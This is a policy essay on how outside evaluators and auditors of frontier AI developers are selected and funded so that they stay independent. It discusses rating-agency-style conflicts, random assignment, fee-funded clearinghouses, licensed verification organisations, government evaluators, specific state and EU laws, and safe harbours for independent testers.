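Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would stop a developer from picking the auditor with the weakest contract, but it could still pick the one with the most lenient judgement. Brundage and colleagues consider other ways of paying auditors an urgent open question.

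They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw a lax auditor's accreditation. The auditor would then lose all of its clients, so leniency towards any one of them would be riskier. This would work only if inspections detected leniency. Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certificates, and many still reported false readings.

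Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she observed that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without such standards, an auditor has to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra would rather companies made the evidence public so that standards could develop.

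Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, proposed terms for evaluators working inside a company. The evaluators would work there continuously and publish a full report at least every three months. The developer would have to give them any information they asked for or explain its specific reason for refusing. In Apollo's pilot, by contrast, the evaluator has to negotiate for more information.

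Serious disputes would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government if that failed. The developer would also publish its response to the recommendations. These terms would make it harder for the developer to ignore or hide a finding, but it would still select the evaluator.

Some protections depend less on contracts. SecureBio keeps part of each test within the organisation and compares models' scores on the private and shared parts, which could reveal whether a developer had trained on the shared questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions, which would have mattered less if such a system had kept the benchmark's questions and answers private.

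### Who pays and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) see the same danger in letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

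Paying evaluators from a common fund helps little if developers still choose them, which is why the Gujarat experiment also assigned auditors at random. The evaluator in the earlier example hopes for $2 million of further work and would lose an expected $600,000 by reporting unfavourably. A fund alone would not reduce that loss. If another body picks the next evaluator by lottery from four qualified groups, each has a 25 per cent chance whatever it reported last time, so the expected loss falls to zero. A committee that listened to developers' complaints might bring back some of the loss. If a complaint reduced an evaluator's chance by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be $100,000.

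### From a fee to a published report

Kalkar and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers would no longer choose their evaluators or decide how to fund them. The law would require a company to pay a fee into a fund before releasing a model. The fee would depend on how many models the company has, how much they have changed and how hard they are to assess. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

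The fund's administrator invites bids from organisations that a separate oversight body has approved for this kind of work. Each bidder submits a plan specifying the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence it will need. An allocation committee considers expertise and security first, and compares prices only among bids that pass. If several groups qualify, the committee can rotate the work among them. The company may object to the winner by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it may not pick a replacement.

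If the company refuses the evaluator's request, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacks evidence can report that it could not reach a conclusion, so the company cannot pass by withholding records.

The administrator pays the evaluator in instalments as agreed stages of the work are completed, and pays no extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures. The evaluator may not sell the company advice on fixing the faults it finds. This rule would also exclude much of the consulting that creates Accenture's conflict of interest.

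The company can then correct the faults or dispute them. The fund pays a second group to review any disputed finding, and neither the company nor the first evaluator can veto this. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and a regulator or court also receives it if the faults need correcting. The public gets a formal statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymized trends across many evaluations.

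This scheme would remove the developer's power to choose its evaluator and most of the pressure from repeat business. It is weaker on publication, because the public could learn less from a formal statement than it did from METR's redacted assessment. The evaluator would also still have to know what to ask for, because an arbitrator cannot order a company to hand over a record that nobody outside knows exists.

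Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, which might bid for such work. The paper acknowledges that many of the necessary bodies do not exist yet.

### Money, expertise and control of the fund

Evaluators' salaries are unlikely to be the main obstacle. If five developers each had three teams of six people, at $400,000 per person per year including overheads, the total would be $36 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year building up evaluation. But the plan would need 90 skilled evaluators, and METR has only about 35 employees. Smaller developers could still struggle with the fees, which is one reason for the sliding scale.

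The shortage of evaluators also limits what assigning them can achieve. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center's concern that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' staff. If all the qualified groups think alike, choosing among them by lottery will not produce a different answer. Kalkar and colleagues want training and professional certificates to widen the field, but both take years to establish.

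Developers might also gain influence over the fund, especially if they can stop paying. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply dismiss a critic, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust. An AI fund that received 40 per cent of its income from one voluntary contributor would have to consider how that company would react to every rule it made.

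Compulsory fees weaken a funder's threat to withdraw its money. American public companies have to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) whether or not they like its inspections. Drug companies have to pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but Congress must renew that programme every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Funders can therefore still influence how a compulsory system works, even if no company can choose its reviewer.

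The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body, funded by industry fees, to accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Joining would be voluntary, so the companies with most to hide might stay out unless customers or the law gave them strong reason to join. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made American agencies more open to partisan influence. An administration that controlled the assignments could favour friendly companies or send the toughest auditors to the others. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could be a nonprofit, which might provide some protection.

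A plan for independent assessments published by Tech Policy Press is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies and calls for governments to create similar institutions before a disaster forces them to. TÜV began in the nineteenth century with associations of steam boiler owners who paid to have their own boilers inspected. The owners wanted honest inspectors because an explosion would have destroyed their factories. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from an unsafe model, so voluntary funding is less reliable for them.

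### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private groups with a government licence to check AI systems. Fathom, which promotes the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government would set the safety outcomes and licensed groups would compete to verify them. Developers would opt in to earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

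A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts, but the selection effect remains as long as licensed evaluators compete for developers' business. In the earlier example of honest evaluators, a model's safeguards fail in 10 per cent of attacks. If the developer picked one of five licensed groups, using forecasts with the same correlation of 0.5, the expected estimate would be about 8.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the oversight body picked one of the five at random.

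Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to take part but also to look for the organisation most likely to pass them. California's SB 813, passed in September, created a state designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one.

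### Government evaluators

A government institute such as AISI does not depend on a developer's fees, but without legal powers it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, along with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Such powers would secure access more directly than a voluntary contract could.

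The power to test is of little use without people who can run the tests. Founders Pledge, which funds work on AI evaluation, found that regulators could demand tests but often lacked the means to test for the right risks or compare results. It also warned that a later government could dismantle the institutions that do this work.

Governments may have conflicts of interest too. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says that President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access. It also notes reports that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in what its own evaluators found about OpenAI and its rivals.

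### Who chooses and pays under the law

| Law or code | Outside evaluation | Who chooses and pays | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | "Financially independent" of frontier companies |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluation of models that may pose systemic risk | The developer appoints evaluators and gives them free access | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
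| California SB 53 | No audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Illinois has the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Charnock and colleagues quote the law's requirement that a developer "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. The auditor must be financially independent of frontier companies. Read strictly, this would exclude any auditor the developer paid, but it presumably rules out only ownership and perhaps other business. In that case, Accenture's joint venture could be a problem but an ordinary audit fee would not.

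The audit also checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements, one of which is to publish a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A company whose framework promises less might therefore pass more easily. AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research, and the law will create the kind of work AVERI wants auditors to do.

The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models. Fortune (2026) described the code of practice as a kind of blueprint for complying with the Act, and reported that it requires free access for external evaluators of the riskiest models. Developers that sign the code must appoint independent evaluators, unless they search early and cannot find qualified ones. That exception could matter because so few groups can do the work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators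 of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so regulators were still working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also protects whistleblowers, so staff can raise concerns without relying on an evaluator the company chose. Neither law requires an audit, so the states don't have to decide whether an auditor is independent.

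Two federal proposals, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (a discussion draft) and the FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in July 2026), would go further than Illinois by requiring checks every six months by government-licensed organisations. Licensing would set a minimum standard for evaluators, but developers might still be able to choose among them, depending on who made the assignments.

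Self-assessment is still the usual approach elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal provisions and found that 90 relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with provisions that offered a choice counted as both. The stronger requirements for independence often came from existing rules on banking or data protection, where regulators already had experience of outside audits. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company.

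### Testing without an invitation

These schemes all cover appointed evaluators. An outsider who tests a public model without asking the developer is not chosen or paid by it, and can publish without its approval. But the developer can still close the tester's account or threaten legal action. Adan and colleagues cite calls for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test in good faith.

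A useful safe harbour would protect testers from losing access as well as from lawsuits, because a tester whose account has been closed cannot continue. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to those who follow established good practice, so that criminals could not gain it by claiming to do research. This limit is sensible, but if the developer decided what counted as good practice, it would again be choosing its evaluators. An independent panel could decide instead.

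Existing protections are narrower. The American law on consumer reviews that the court cited in CrowdStrike's case may void some contract terms that forbid customers from publishing assessments, but it does not require a company to keep a customer's account open. Developers that sign the EU's code promise not to retaliate, through the courts or by technical means, against external evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. This promise applies to evaluators the developer has given access under the code.

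The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give licensed verification organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Developers could no longer sue to punish a licensed evaluator for an honest mistake, but someone harmed by a careless favourable report might not be able to sue either. The immunity would not cover uninvited testers, who have no licence and often no institution to pay for a lawyer.
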